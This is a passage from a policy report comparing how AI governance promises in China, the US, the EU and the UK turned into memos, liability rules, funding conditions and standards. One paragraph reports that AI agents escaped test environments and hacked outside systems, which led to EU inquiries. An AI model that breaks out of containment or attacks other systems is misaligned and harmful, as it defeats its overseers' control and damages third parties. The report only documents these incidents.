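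Concordia AI is a useful source because it reads far more Chinese documents than most foreign analysts. It also wants China to take advanced risks seriously, and in 2026 it joined TC260's working group on AI safety. Its conclusions have still been fairly restrained. In its review of 2024, it found the most notable progress in high-level guidance and voluntary standards, and little new in binding national regulation. The 2026 edition of its main report came out on 14 July, three days before Xi's speech.

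Local legislation has since become more common. Shenzhen and Shanghai passed the first city regulations on AI in 2022. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the state-run news weekly Liaowang, describes another eight in preparation by October 2026, in the provinces of Guangdong and Jiangsu and the cities of Hangzhou, Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi, Xiamen and Guangzhou. All of them are titled as measures to promote AI or its industry. According to Liaowang, they all contain firmer safety rules than the first two. Its interviewees include an official working on Hangzhou's draft, so that judgement may be generous.

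Much of the safety content gathers existing national requirements in one place, such as model assessments, ethics reviews and labels on AI-generated content. Copying them costs a province little and could still help local inspectors. A few clauses go further:

- **Jiangsu** would give people a right to an understandable explanation when an algorithm's decision in health care, finance, justice or public administration may affect their interests.
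- **Hangzhou** would make providers assess their algorithms for fairness, and would require records of government decisions that AI helped to make. It also wants to prevent employers from using AI as a pretext for unlawful dismissals.
- **Nanjing** would allow limited trials of new products whose risks are still uncertain, and have labour officials monitor the effects of AI on jobs.

These clauses contradict the simplest version of the theory that local governments care only about growth. But they are still drafts, and the companion rule shows that an expensive duty can change before the final text. The economic chapters are also much more developed. Several cities would set up industrial funds that allow for failed investments, and most of the drafts support one-person companies that run on AI. Liaowang reports no safety budget or numerical safety target in any of the drafts.

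Local rules also cannot settle the largest questions, such as who is responsible when AI injures someone. The State Council listed that question as a subject for research in 2017, and the lawyers and officials whom Liaowang interviewed want national legislation to decide it.

Shenzhen's regulation has been in force long enough for the city's legislature to inspect how it was working. The regulation requires an assessment before high-risk AI applications launch, and lighter disclosure for the rest. It also requires the city to publish lists of possible uses for AI. The legislature found that officials were better at publishing these lists than at getting anyone to use the AI. Liaowang's account of the inspection mentions no findings about the high-risk assessments.

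## Promised laws and agency rules in the US, the EU and the UK

The US, the EU and the UK publish more of their drafts and reasons than China does, so outsiders can sometimes see why a promise changed as well as when. The evidence of cause is strong when one document requires officials to write or rewrite another. When a lobbying letter or a speech merely comes shortly before a weaker text, the documents show only which came first. American safeguards on government AI remained in place after the executive order behind them was revoked, though some protections were removed. The EU abandoned its AI liability directive but began to enforce duties on general-purpose models that were not in its early strategies. The UK has still not introduced the AI bill it promised.

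### American safeguards on agencies' own AI

Trump's Executive Order 13960 of December 2020 (Federal Register, 2020) has nine principles that agencies "shall" follow, such as accuracy, transparency and regular monitoring. It contains few specific duties, so an agency could claim that its AI was accurate without running any particular test. Agencies did have to list their AI systems and then, within 120 days, plan how to fix or retire any that broke the principles. But they only had to "strive to implement" those plans, within existing resources.

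Congress gave the promise a firmer basis in the AI in Government Act of 2020, which required the White House budget office, OMB, to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI. A second act, in 2022, required OMB's director to consider the principles in Trump's order when writing the guidance, according to the statute's text on CustomsMobile. Biden's Order 14110 also called for the guidance, which the 2020 act already required.

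The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) published a draft in November 2023 and received about 200 comments. It replied to them in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). Some commenters feared that each agency's chief AI officer could waive the safeguards too easily. OMB kept the waivers, but required officers to recertify them every year and publish a summary of each. Others asked OMB to make agencies' budgets depend on compliance, and it refused. This consultation provides better evidence than most that comments changed a policy, because OMB itself attributed the change on waivers to them.

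The final memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), known as M-24-10, came out on 28 March 2024. It set nine minimum practices for AI that affects people's safety or rights, and six more for AI that affects rights. Agencies had to adopt them by 1 December 2024 or stop using the AI. For example, if an agency relied on AI to deny someone a benefit, it had to tell that person and, where practicable, offer a human review.

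Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, only seven weeks after the deadline, through the order recorded in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). The memo, M-24-10, remained in force. Three days later Trump signed Order 14179, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which gave the budget office (OMB) 60 days to revise the memo to suit a policy of American AI "dominance". The replacement, M-25-21, came out on 3 April, ten days late. It "rescinds and replaces" M-24-10, according to the text in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) from AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents. The comparison below uses Young's text of the old memo and OMB's official copy of the new one.

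| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered | "Safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" uses | One category, "high-impact" uses |
| Testing before use | In conditions close to real use | Kept, with a plan for reducing risks |
| Impact assessment | Purpose, risks and data quality | Kept, with a cost analysis and the signature of the official who accepts the risk |
| Independent review | A separate practice | Part of the impact assessment |
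| Monitoring | Continuous, with human review at least once a year | Continuous, with periodic human review "where feasible" |
| Staff training and human oversight | Required | Kept |
| Human review and appeal | Required where practicable | Kept, "when appropriate" |
| Discrimination | Test for disparities between groups, reduce them and monitor | No separate practice; the assessment covers planned measures against expected harms |
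| Telling people about adverse decisions | Required | Gone |
| Choosing a human alternative | Required where practicable | Gone, except in pilots "when possible" |
| Public involvement | Consult affected communities | Let users and the public send feedback |
| Waivers | Chief AI officer's written decision, reported within 30 days and summarised in public | Kept, almost word for word |
| Exempting a use on the presumed-risky list | Chief AI officer only, after a risk assessment, with a report to the budget office | Any "appropriate" official, with written notice to the chief AI officer |
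| Pilots | No general exemption | Exempt if small, short and certified |
| Deadline | 1 December 2024, with extensions of up to a year | 3 April 2026 |

Most of the technical and managerial safeguards survived. Those that were dropped mainly concerned discrimination and what individuals can find out or choose for themselves. Covington's *OMB Issues First Trump 2.0 Era Requirements* (2025), a law firm analysis, lists much the same losses. Losing the notice requirement probably matters most, because it also weakens the right of appeal that the budget office kept. Someone who never learns that AI contributed to a refusal is unlikely to challenge the AI's part in it.

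Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) found the continuity between the memos more striking than the change. It wrongly treats public disclosure of waivers as new, since Young had already required that. It also notes that the new list of presumed high-impact uses omits election infrastructure and the copying of a person's likeness without consent. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) calls the new approach more flexible and agency-driven. The clearest example is that less senior officials can now exempt a listed use, and the agency no longer has to report the exemption automatically to the budget office.

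Order 14179 required the revision, but it doesn't explain why the budget office removed notice and kept appeals. In a statement from the White House (2025), Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy" for agencies' slow adoption of AI, which could be a reason to remove any of the practices. A month before the new memo, a coalition led by the ACLU (2025) had sent a letter asking the administration to preserve the main safeguards and pointing out that Trump had begun the policy in his first term. The budget office preserved many of them, but the letter may have made no difference, because the two acts and Trump's own order already gave the office reasons to do so.

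The American case suggests that rules can outlive a strategy if they also rest on something else, such as a statute. No statute required Order 14110's duty on developers to report their safety tests, and that duty ended with the order. Friedler and Selbst (2025) argue in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* that intermediate instruments like these memos seldom get the recognition they deserve. Friedler contributed to the Biden memo, so she has an interest in its being seen as important, but the memo's survival in altered form supports the argument.

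Whether the commitment counts as operationalized or diluted depends on which earlier policy it is compared with. Agencies now have specific practices and a deadline, which Trump's 2020 principles did not give them, but people affected by government AI have fewer protections than under the 2024 memo.

Agencies can narrow the rules further by how they interpret the memo. On 27 August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Pre-employment screening is on the list of presumed high-impact uses, but the safeguards apply only when an AI output is "a principal basis" for a decision. The office reasoned that if an official independently reviews the evidence and then adopts the AI's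 result, the official's own judgement is the basis.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to this conclusion. An AI system's summary or recommendation can strongly affect who gets a job, and the agency would not have to test the system for that use. The 2024 memo had the same "principal basis" test, so this gap predates the Trump revision. But Young also told agencies to train staff against automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion too readily, and the new memo's training requirement does not mention it. That bias is the main reason to doubt that reviewers will be as independent as the personnel office assumes. Agencies have made similar choices elsewhere. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported that several reclassified risky uses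 around the April 2026 deadline.

### The European liability directive

In its White Paper of February 2020, the European Commission said that people harmed by AI should have the same protection as people harmed by other technologies. According to an accompanying report, most national laws require victims to prove that someone was at fault and that the fault caused the damage, which is hard when nobody outside the company can see how a system reached its result. The Commission asked for views on easing the burden of proof and on strict liability for especially risky AI, which would make the operator pay for damage even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. The European Parliament supported strict liability for high-risk systems in a resolution that October.

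The Commission had become more cautious by the time it proposed the AI Liability Directive on 28 September 2022. It left strict liability for a review five years after the rules took effect and offered victims two procedural aids instead. A rejected job applicant, for instance, could use them as follows:

1. The applicant presents enough evidence to make a claim for damages plausible and asks the company for records about its high-risk system.
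2. If the company refuses, a court can order it to disclose what is necessary and proportionate.
3. If the company disobeys, the court presumes that it broke its duty of care. The company can try to disprove this.
4. Once fault is established, the court can presume that the fault affected the system's output, if that is reasonably likely. The applicant still has to show that the output caused the harm.

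BEUC, the European consumer organisation, objected in 2022 that the proposed directive would still require victims to prove fault, while companies argued that it would duplicate other rules. Lawmakers then put the proposal aside until they had finished the AI Act. In September 2024 a study for the Parliament's research service recommended turning it into a broader regulation on software liability. A few months later, a draft opinion for the Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary.

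On 11 February 2025 the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal in its annual work programme, citing "no foreseeable agreement", and said it would assess whether to propose something else. It formally withdrew the directive that October. Axel Voss, the German conservative guiding the text through the Parliament, called the decision a strategic mistake that would leave victims with a patchwork of national laws and favour large technology companies. At the time of the February listing, Voss had only just begun a new consultation and the Parliament had not voted, so the Commission was predicting that there would be no agreement. It may have been correct, given how divided the Parliament and the member states were.

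The Commission published the work programme on the same day that the American vice president, JD Vance, criticised European technology regulation at a summit in Paris, and some observers connected the two. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told the *Financial Times* that the push to simplify AI rules came from Europe's own wish to be competitive. The shared date is weak evidence of a link, because the Commission prepares its work programme over months. American pressure during those months could still have mattered, but the published documents don't show whether it did.

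The EU kept part of the promise in the revised Product Liability Directive, which it adopted in October 2024. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. Injured people must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. Courts can order disclosure of evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive is more generous to these victims than the withdrawn proposal would have been.

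The revised Product Liability Directive covers a much narrower range of harm than the AI Liability Directive would have. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not for discrimination or purely financial loss. A patient injured by faulty diagnostic software could therefore claim under it, while an applicant wrongly rejected by a recruitment system would still depend on national law. The Commission dropped the AI Liability Directive, but its wider commitment to liability rules for AI is better described as diluted than dropped.

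### European duties on general-purpose models

Neither the White Paper nor the Commission's AI Act proposal of April 2021 promised specific duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their products. The proposal regulated AI according to its intended use, so it did not fit models with thousands of possible uses well. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while lawmakers were still negotiating, and in June 2023 the Parliament voted to put duties on the developers of such models.

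France, Germany and Italy resisted in November 2023, proposing codes of conduct for these models with no penalties at first, partly to protect European developers. The final agreement that December was firmer and required all providers to document their models and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of models with "systemic risk" would also have to evaluate and secure those models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold only the largest models exceed.

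These duties are brief, so the Act called for a code of practice to explain them. Independent experts wrote several drafts, taking comments from companies, researchers and campaigners. The code was due by 2 May 2025 and came out on 10 July. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the last chapter, developers should write down in advance which risks they would consider unacceptable, test their models against those limits, and report their results to the Commission's AI Office. The chapter also sets reporting deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

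Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show the Commission another way in which it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act.

In July 2025, more than 40 European companies asked the EU to pause the Act for two years. The duties on general-purpose models still began on schedule on 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them by demanding information, evaluating models, restricting their sale and fining providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the EU did postpone several duties for high-risk systems.

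Lobbying alone cannot explain this difference, because companies had asked for a pause in both sets of duties. The number of approvals each set needed may be a better explanation. High-risk duties rely on technical standards from an outside committee and on enforcement by 27 member states. For general-purpose models, the Commission could work with a short code and enforce the rules itself. It also has far fewer companies to supervise, and several had already published their own safety policies. The documents fit this explanation, but they would also fit a political decision to give priority to the most powerful models.

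Anthropic and OpenAI will probably be the first important test. Both disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October 2026 the Commission had asked them how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report from that day that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month.

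The main legal question, which a court may eventually have to decide, is whether the Act applies to testing inside a company. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this covers the incidents. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which arguably includes tests in which agents break into outside systems. The Act also requires providers of models with systemic risk to address risks that arise from a model's "development", a requirement that would mean little if all development were exempt.

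The duties on these models are already operationalized in the sense used here, because the Commission has powers, a published code and a record of who signed it. The Commission has asked questions, but it has not yet shown that it will enforce the duties by restricting or fining a leading developer.

### The British AI bill

Labour had already softened its manifesto pledge by the King's Speech of July 2024, which listed no AI bill for that session. But in November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told a *Financial Times* conference that legislation would come within the next year. He said it would turn the voluntary testing agreements between AI companies and the government into legal obligations, and make the AI Safety Institute more independent of ministers. The January 2025 promise of a spring consultation fitted this timetable, but no consultation had opened by the end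 of spring.

The reasons given for the delay changed. In February 2025 the *Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in line with the Trump administration, and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June it reported a further delay of at least a year, because Kyle now wanted a "comprehensive" bill that would also deal with copyright. The government has also argued that existing regulators should oversee most uses of AI because they know their industries. This is a reasonable argument against a general AI law, but a weaker one against the original pledge, because no existing regulator is responsible for how companies develop the most powerful models.

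Adding copyright probably made agreement harder. Musicians, writers and film companies were already fighting the government over whether AI developers could train on their work without permission. Bowen advised sponsors to shrink a policy until fewer people had to approve it, but ministers widened the bill. A narrow bill on a few developers could have avoided the copyright dispute, although the companies and possibly Washington would still have opposed it.

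Critics of the delay object mainly that it leaves safety testing dependent on developers' goodwill. Developers let the British institute test their models voluntarily, so a company could refuse access or release a model despite a worrying result. In December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians supported a campaign by ControlAI, an advocacy group, for binding rules on the most powerful systems. In a survey published in March 2025 by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72% of the British public said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. The questions were about AI in general, so the result is only indirect evidence of support for this bill.

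Reporters had sources inside the government, which makes the evidence of American influence stronger than timing alone would. It is still weaker than the evidence in the US, where a signed order specified what the budget office had to revise. No published British document gives alignment with Washington as the reason for missing the spring consultation. The early delays and the softer wording both came under Keir Starmer, so a change of prime minister cannot explain them.

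The 2026 King's Speech again omitted an AI bill, so the commitment is best classified as postponed, with no date set. The inspection and testing powers proposed in the cybersecurity bill would address part of the critics' case, because companies could no longer refuse access. However, the powers would not necessarily require companies to fix the problems inspectors found. Ministers now put an international agreement first, so the timing of a dedicated British bill depends partly on other governments.

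## What funding calls ask for and pay for

A government can influence AI without a new law by attaching terms to its funding. A funding call can pay for research on making AI safer. It can also require precautions from applicants who plan to use AI in projects on other subjects, such as policing or farming. National strategies tend to mention the safety research but not the precautions, although the precautions could affect many more projects.

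### Safeguards in American grant notices

American public housing officials bought security cameras with federal crime-prevention grants, and some used them with facial recognition to watch tenants. When members of Congress asked the housing department to step in, it answered that nobody had broken the rules because the grant terms did not mention facial recognition. It banned automated surveillance in later grants. *One Bad NOFO?*, by Dan Bateyko and Karen Levy of Cornell University, opens with this case because agencies can rarely add conditions once a grant has begun. A NOFO, or notice of funding opportunity, is the document in which an agency describes a grant, how it will judge applications and what recipients may not do.

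Bateyko and Levy collected the notices from Grants.gov, the federal grants website. They excluded defence and intelligence agencies, which left 40,514 complete notices from 2009 to 2024. They then searched for 13 terms taken from the White House's AI memos, such as "machine learning" and "foundation model", and found 633 notices containing at least one. They read these and discarded irrelevant ones, such as notices that mentioned AI only in a standard appendix, which left 407.

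| What the notice does | Notices |
|---|---|
| Funds research on AI or its applications | 124 |
| Suggests AI as a tool for some other goal | 109 |
| Funds education and training in AI | 108 |
| Funds the making or use of an AI tool | 60 |
| Encourages work with AI businesses | 6 |

Only nine of the 407 notices (2%) set explicit limits or disclosure rules for AI. Gaikwad and colleagues cite the same figure. One notice can lead to dozens of grants or to none, so the study does not show that 2% of AI grants or funding came with safeguards.

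Some of the nine calls set conditions that had little to do with safety. The Library of Congress banned generative AI in the production of teaching materials, and the National Endowment for the Humanities discouraged it in media projects. One State Department programme refused AI projects partly because it had nobody who could evaluate them. Other conditions were closer to what the strategies promised. The health department asked applicants to show that they knew the principles of safe and responsible AI in Biden's order, and the Environmental Protection Agency refused to fund "black box" methods for treating water pollution. In 2018 the National Institute of Justice, which funds research on crime, required winners to hand over their prototypes for detecting human trafficking so that a third party could audit them.

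Bateyko and Levy also found 25 notices in areas where AI could affect people's rights. In one, the National Institute of Justice asked for tools to predict which people on probation or parole would reoffend. The budget office's memos would probably require a federal agency that used such a tool to test it and assess its effects, but they place no such duty on a state or university that builds the same tool with a federal grant.

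The budget office seems to have left this gap on purpose. Its 2024 memo expressly exempted grants, although advocacy groups had asked it to include them, and the 2025 replacement does not cover them either. The Biden administration did make DNA screening a condition of research money under the same executive order. The 2024 memo suggested that agencies could apply its practices to grants voluntarily, but Bateyko and Levy read 22 agencies' compliance plans and found only two brief mentions of grants.

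The National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health, which fund much of the country's basic research, are missing from the study, probably because they publish their notices on their own websites. Bateyko and Levy also ignored general rules, such as those on data management, unless the notice applied them to AI, so a medical AI project may have faced an ethics board that the study did not count. Nine is probably too low for the whole government, but the missing notices would have to be very different from those studied to overturn the finding that AI-specific conditions are rare.

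Some agencies funded work on AI risk without setting conditions on anyone else's AI. In 2024, for example, the State Department offered a grant to reduce the risk that AI helps people design dangerous chemicals.

### An NSF safety programme and its aftermath

The clearest US example of government funding for safety research is NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme. NSF announced it in February 2023 with the charitable funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, and planned to spend $20 million over two years. Applicants had to define "safe" for their system and explain how they would provide evidence of safety, by experiment or mathematical proof. They could propose ways to test a system under unusually bad conditions, detect odd behaviour after release, or inspect the inner workings of a trained model.

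NSF also excluded projects that made a system safer mainly as a side effect of making it perform better, a rule that few other calls have. Without such a rule, nearly any AI project can qualify as safety work. For example, a team that wanted to improve the accuracy of a self-driving car's vision could call this safety research just because a more accurate car hits fewer people.

NSF announced the first awards, worth $10.9 million, in October 2023. The call's second and last deadline was in January 2024, and NSF does not appear to have opened another round under that name. The programme stopped taking applications a year before Trump returned to office, so the change of president cannot explain why the call had only two rounds, though the new administration could have revived it and did not. Projects from the second round may still be running, because NSF grants of this kind usually last several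 years.

Research on trustworthy AI fared unevenly in the US after January 2025. In April 2025 NSF said it would end awards that no longer fitted its priorities, naming diversity and misinformation as examples, and it cancelled more than a thousand grants within weeks. This put research on biased algorithms at much greater risk of being cut than research on robustness, although Biden's officials had counted both as trustworthy AI. In July, however, NSF included a $20 million institute on trustworthy AI assistants, led by Brown University, in a new round of AI institutes. A project that began in September, recorded in NSF's *EAGER*, gave the National Academy of Sciences $250,000 to hold a workshop and write a research agenda for AI security.

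These awards suggest that the administration mostly narrowed what counted as safety rather than abandoning the subject, but they are too few to show whether total spending rose or fell. DARPA started AI Quantified, a programme on mathematical guarantees for AI, in 2024, a year before the Action Plan recommended that it fund work on interpretable and controllable systems. If DARPA now counts existing projects towards the plan, it may formally meet the recommendation without any new money.

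### Trustworthy AI in Horizon Europe

In 2018, the European Commission promised research money and ethics guidelines, and it later combined the two in Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027. Applicants encounter the idea of trustworthy AI at three stages, and it means something different at each.

| Stage | How it treats trustworthy AI | Power over the project |
|---|---|---|
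| Topic text | Sometimes as the subject, as in the 2021 topic "Verifiable robustness, energy efficiency and transparency for Trustworthy AI" | Decides what applicants propose |
| Scoring | As "technical robustness", which evaluators considered under the ordinary criteria | A poor score can sink a proposal |
| Ethics review | As possible harm, with questions such as whether the system could "stigmatise or discriminate against people" | Reviewers can demand changes before or during the project |

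Evaluators score a proposal on excellence, impact and the quality of its planning, with no separate score for ethics. In the first work programme, applicants who planned to use or develop AI had to explain how robust it would be, even if their research was on another topic, such as crop disease. But robustness was one of many things that evaluators weighed, so a strong proposal could presumably succeed despite a weak answer.

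The ethics review has more force. Applicants fill in a questionnaire. Under Horizon Europe, this includes questions on AI, such as whether the system will influence human decisions and whether it could harm society or the environment. If the answers raise concerns, ethics experts examine the proposal and can add requirements to the grant agreement, such as an independent adviser or a plan for dealing with bias. The Commission can then check whether the project complies. Its 2021 guidance on building ethics into AI design is much more detailed, but applicants do not have to follow it.

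The AI Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, so the ethics review is the main AI-specific check on many EU-funded projects.

The Commission's priorities have shifted since the first programme. In 2021 that programme had topics on verifiable robustness and on gender and racial bias in AI, so trustworthiness was itself a subject of research. In October 2025 the Commission said it would double Horizon Europe's yearly spending on AI to more than €3 billion. The work programme for 2026 and 2027, adopted that December, has a budget of about €14 billion, and its most prominent AI item is a call of around €90 million for the use of AI in science. The newer calls often mention trustworthiness, and researchers who win this money may well build trustworthy systems. But in a call about using AI, trustworthiness is a quality the product should have, and applicants can spend most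 of the budget on other work.

The EU's commitment to trustworthy-AI conditions in research funding counts as operationalized because the Commission applies the conditions, and anyone can read the questionnaire and the model grant agreement. Their effect on projects is much harder to judge. The Commission sends ethics reports to applicants and does not normally publish them, so outsiders cannot see how often reviewers made a team change its AI. The commitment had the vaguest original wording of the twelve, but it turned out better than several precise ones. The most likely reason is that the EU already had an ethics review for research on people, animals and personal data, so adding a page about AI needed few new approvals.

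### British grants and British computers

Britain has funded research on responsible AI through its research councils since before ChatGPT, and the government's AI Security Institute later added its own grants. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds risky research, runs the largest programme.

| Programme | Funder | Start | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy Autonomous Systems | Research councils | 2020 | £33 million |
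| Bridging Responsible AI Divides | Arts and humanities council | 2022 | £15.9 million |
| Responsible AI UK | Research councils | 2023 | £31 million |
| Safeguarded AI | ARIA | 2024 | £59 million |
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | AI Security Institute with the research councils | 2024 | £8.5 million |
| Challenge Fund | AI Security Institute | 2025 | £5 million |
| The Alignment Project | AI Security Institute and partners | 2025 | £15 million, later £27 million |

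The programmes pay for different kinds of work. Bridging Responsible AI Divides brings philosophers, artists and historians into the design of AI. Safeguarded AI supports mathematicians who want to prove that an AI system will stay within set limits. The Systemic AI Safety Grants funded projects on how society copes with AI, with up to £200,000 each in the first round. The Alignment Project funds research on keeping advanced systems under control and acting as their developers intend.

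The Alignment Project is also international and partly private. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, reported that four Canadian researchers had won grants in the project's first round through Canada's own AI safety institute. Companies also contribute, including OpenAI, which gave £5.6 million of the £27 million. Outside money lets the British institute support more work than its own grant budget would allow, but it also means that the total doesn't measure British government spending.

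At face value, the seven programmes add up to about £180 million over most of a decade. The government planned in its July 2025 compute roadmap to spend up to £2 billion by 2030 on public computing for research, including up to £750 million for one supercomputer in Edinburgh. BridgeAI, a programme to help industries such as farming and construction adopt AI, has £100 million. So Britain has put more into research on safe and responsible AI than into this one adoption scheme, but less than a tenth of what it plans to spend on computing. The comparison with computing is a little unfair to the government, because safety researchers also use those computers and hardware costs more than salaries in any field.

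Applicants for other AI projects use the research councils' standard application form, which includes a question about the ethical implications of the work. Reviewers read the answer. The question is the same for applicants in every field and leaves them to decide which AI risks to mention, whereas the European questionnaire lists the risks.

### Chinese calls with safety inside them

The science ministry's largest AI programme is a national "megaproject" that grew out of the 2017 plan. The guide for the programme's first public call of 2026 lists "relatively complete" AI laws and ethical norms among its overall goals, alongside world-leading technology and an internationally competitive industry. The call has four research directions and six tasks, each lasting two years. The first task is to build AI agents that form scientific hypotheses, design experiments and analyse the results. A central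 system should schedule these agents automatically and run them safely, and researchers should write common standards that include limits on what the agents may do.

Safety is therefore a requirement within a project to make AI more capable. This could be an effective way to get safeguards built, since the people who design the agents must also design their limits. It also makes spending on safety impossible to separate from the project's other spending. The Chinese phrase for running safely uses *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security, so a team could reasonably meet the requirement by protecting the agents against hackers.

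The National Natural Science Foundation, China's main funder of basic research, has a programme on interpretable and general AI methods, a title that sounds closer to safety research. In its 2026 guide to the programme, the foundation names poor robustness and poor interpretability as basic flaws of deep learning, and both are standard concerns of AI safety researchers. But the foundation wants to fix them to secure China a leading position in international competition and to make AI more useful to science. The funded directions in NYU Shanghai's *2026 NSFC Major Research Plan* (2026) include neural networks with built-in geometric symmetry and generative models that obey complex physical constraints. Many of these projects would probably not qualify as safety research under the exclusion rule that NSF used in 2023, although a better theory of deep learning could help safety researchers later.

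University of Marburg's *China’s AI Priorities Reflected in Latest Science Funding Call* (2026) describes another of the foundation's calls, which focuses on AI for scientific discovery in fields such as fusion energy and biomanufacturing. The sums for individual projects are fairly modest, but the foundation's total is growing. CGTN's *China boosts 2026 science funding, focusing on basic research* (2026) reports a significant increase in the foundation's budget for basic research.

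Funding amounts for the megaproject have become harder to find. In 2018 the science ministry published a budget of 870 million yuan for the programme's first call. The English notice for this year's call, NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on “Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence”* (2026), gives detailed eligibility rules, including the earliest acceptable birth date, but no budget. Applicants are directed to log in for the full guide.

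Chinese funders have less need to write ethics conditions into each call because the April 2026 ethics measures already require committee review of AI projects, whoever funds them. As written, this requirement applies more widely than the European review, which covers only EU grants.

Chinese research on the safety of the most advanced AI systems is increasing. Concordia AI counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). It identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities, and found that Shanghai AI Lab helped write about one paper in ten. Much of the money for this research is probably public, paid through salaries and general grants that are not labelled as safety funding.

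Researchers outside universities and state laboratories have far less funding. Nick Corvino argued in the newsletter ChinaTalk on 5 October 2026 that independent safety groups in China have "basically no money". Concordia AI discussed safety funding in a briefing ten days later. EconoTimes then looked for figures to test Corvino's claim and found none specific enough. Chinese charities received 151 billion yuan in donations in 2023, of which 14.6 billion went to scientific research, but nobody has separated out the amount for AI safety. Foreign donors, who fund much of this work in Britain and the United States, must either register an office in China or send the money through a Chinese partner's bank account.

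### One ratio and its problems

It would be useful to know what share of each government's AI research money goes to safety. NSF in 2023 is one of the few cases where both numbers are public. NSF gave $10.9 million to the first Safe Learning-Enabled Systems projects, and by its own account it was spending about $700 million a year on AI:

safety share = $10.9 million / $700 million ≈ 1.6%

The numerator is doubtful because it includes private money, while the denominator is federal. The grants also pay for several years of work, and the $700 million is for one year. The numerator leaves out the $20 million institute for trustworthy AI in law and society that NSF and NIST announced in 2023. The share rises to 4.4% if the institute's whole cost counts as safety, or to 2.1% if only one of its five years counts. Adding NSF's research on privacy, fairness and cybersecurity would raise it further,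 and each addition is defensible.

One agency's accounts leave so much room for choice that a ranking of countries would mostly reflect how each labels its projects. In June 2023 the British government announced £54 million for "secure and trustworthy AI research", including £31 million for Responsible AI UK and £13 million for projects that use AI to cut carbon emissions. The carbon projects have little to do with whether the AI is safe, so a researcher who relied on the announcement would overstate safety funding by at least £13 million. In China the total could be too high or too low, because the interpretability programme would inflate it and the safety work inside the science-agent task would be missing from it.

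The denominators are just as uncertain. Bateyko and Levy checked their 407 notices against the short summaries on Grants.gov and found that only 17% of the summaries mentioned AI, so a total for American AI grants based on those summaries would miss most of them. For China, Xie and colleagues have analysed the National Natural Science Foundation's AI applications and grants from 2018 to 2024, which could supply a denominator for that funder but not for the megaproject or the provinces. Military and intelligence spending is largely secret in all these countries, and it may include some of the most serious work on whether AI systems can be controlled.

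Chinese experts have discussed setting a minimum level of funding for AI safety research. A government that set one would need an exclusion rule like NSF's, because otherwise the easiest way for a research group to reach the minimum would be to rename an existing project.

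## European standards for high-risk AI

Unlike funding conditions, which bind only people who want public money, the AI Act's high-risk duties will bind any company that sells software in the EU for uses such as sorting job applications, marking exams or deciding who gets credit. The Act sets out these duties in a few broad articles and leaves the engineering detail to JTC 21's harmonised standards. Most of those standards are unfinished, which is partly why the EU has postponed the duties.

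### How a legal article becomes a standard

Since 1985 the EU has divided this kind of work between legislators and engineers. Legislators set "essential requirements" for a product, and private standards bodies work out how a manufacturer can meet them. In February 2026 the European Commission explained how this works for AI, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The main steps are:

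1. The Commission sends the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC a request. In May 2023 it asked for AI standards, and in 2025 it amended the request to match the final Act. The European Commission lists ten areas, including risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity.
2. Experts in JTC 21 write a draft. They join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings and give legal advice, but they do not write the text or vote.
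3. The national bodies open the draft to public comment, which is called the enquiry, and vote on it. A draft needs enough countries in favour, and those countries must have a large enough share of the population.
4. The experts deal with the comments, and the national bodies normally hold a second, formal vote.
5. The Commission checks whether the finished standard fits the Act.
6. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

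A standard has legal effect only once it is cited. Companies that follow it then get a "presumption of conformity", which means that a regulator who thinks their system breaks the Act has to prove it. The presumption covers only the articles that the standard addresses. For example, a company that follows a standard on quality management would still have to show in some other way that people can oversee its product.

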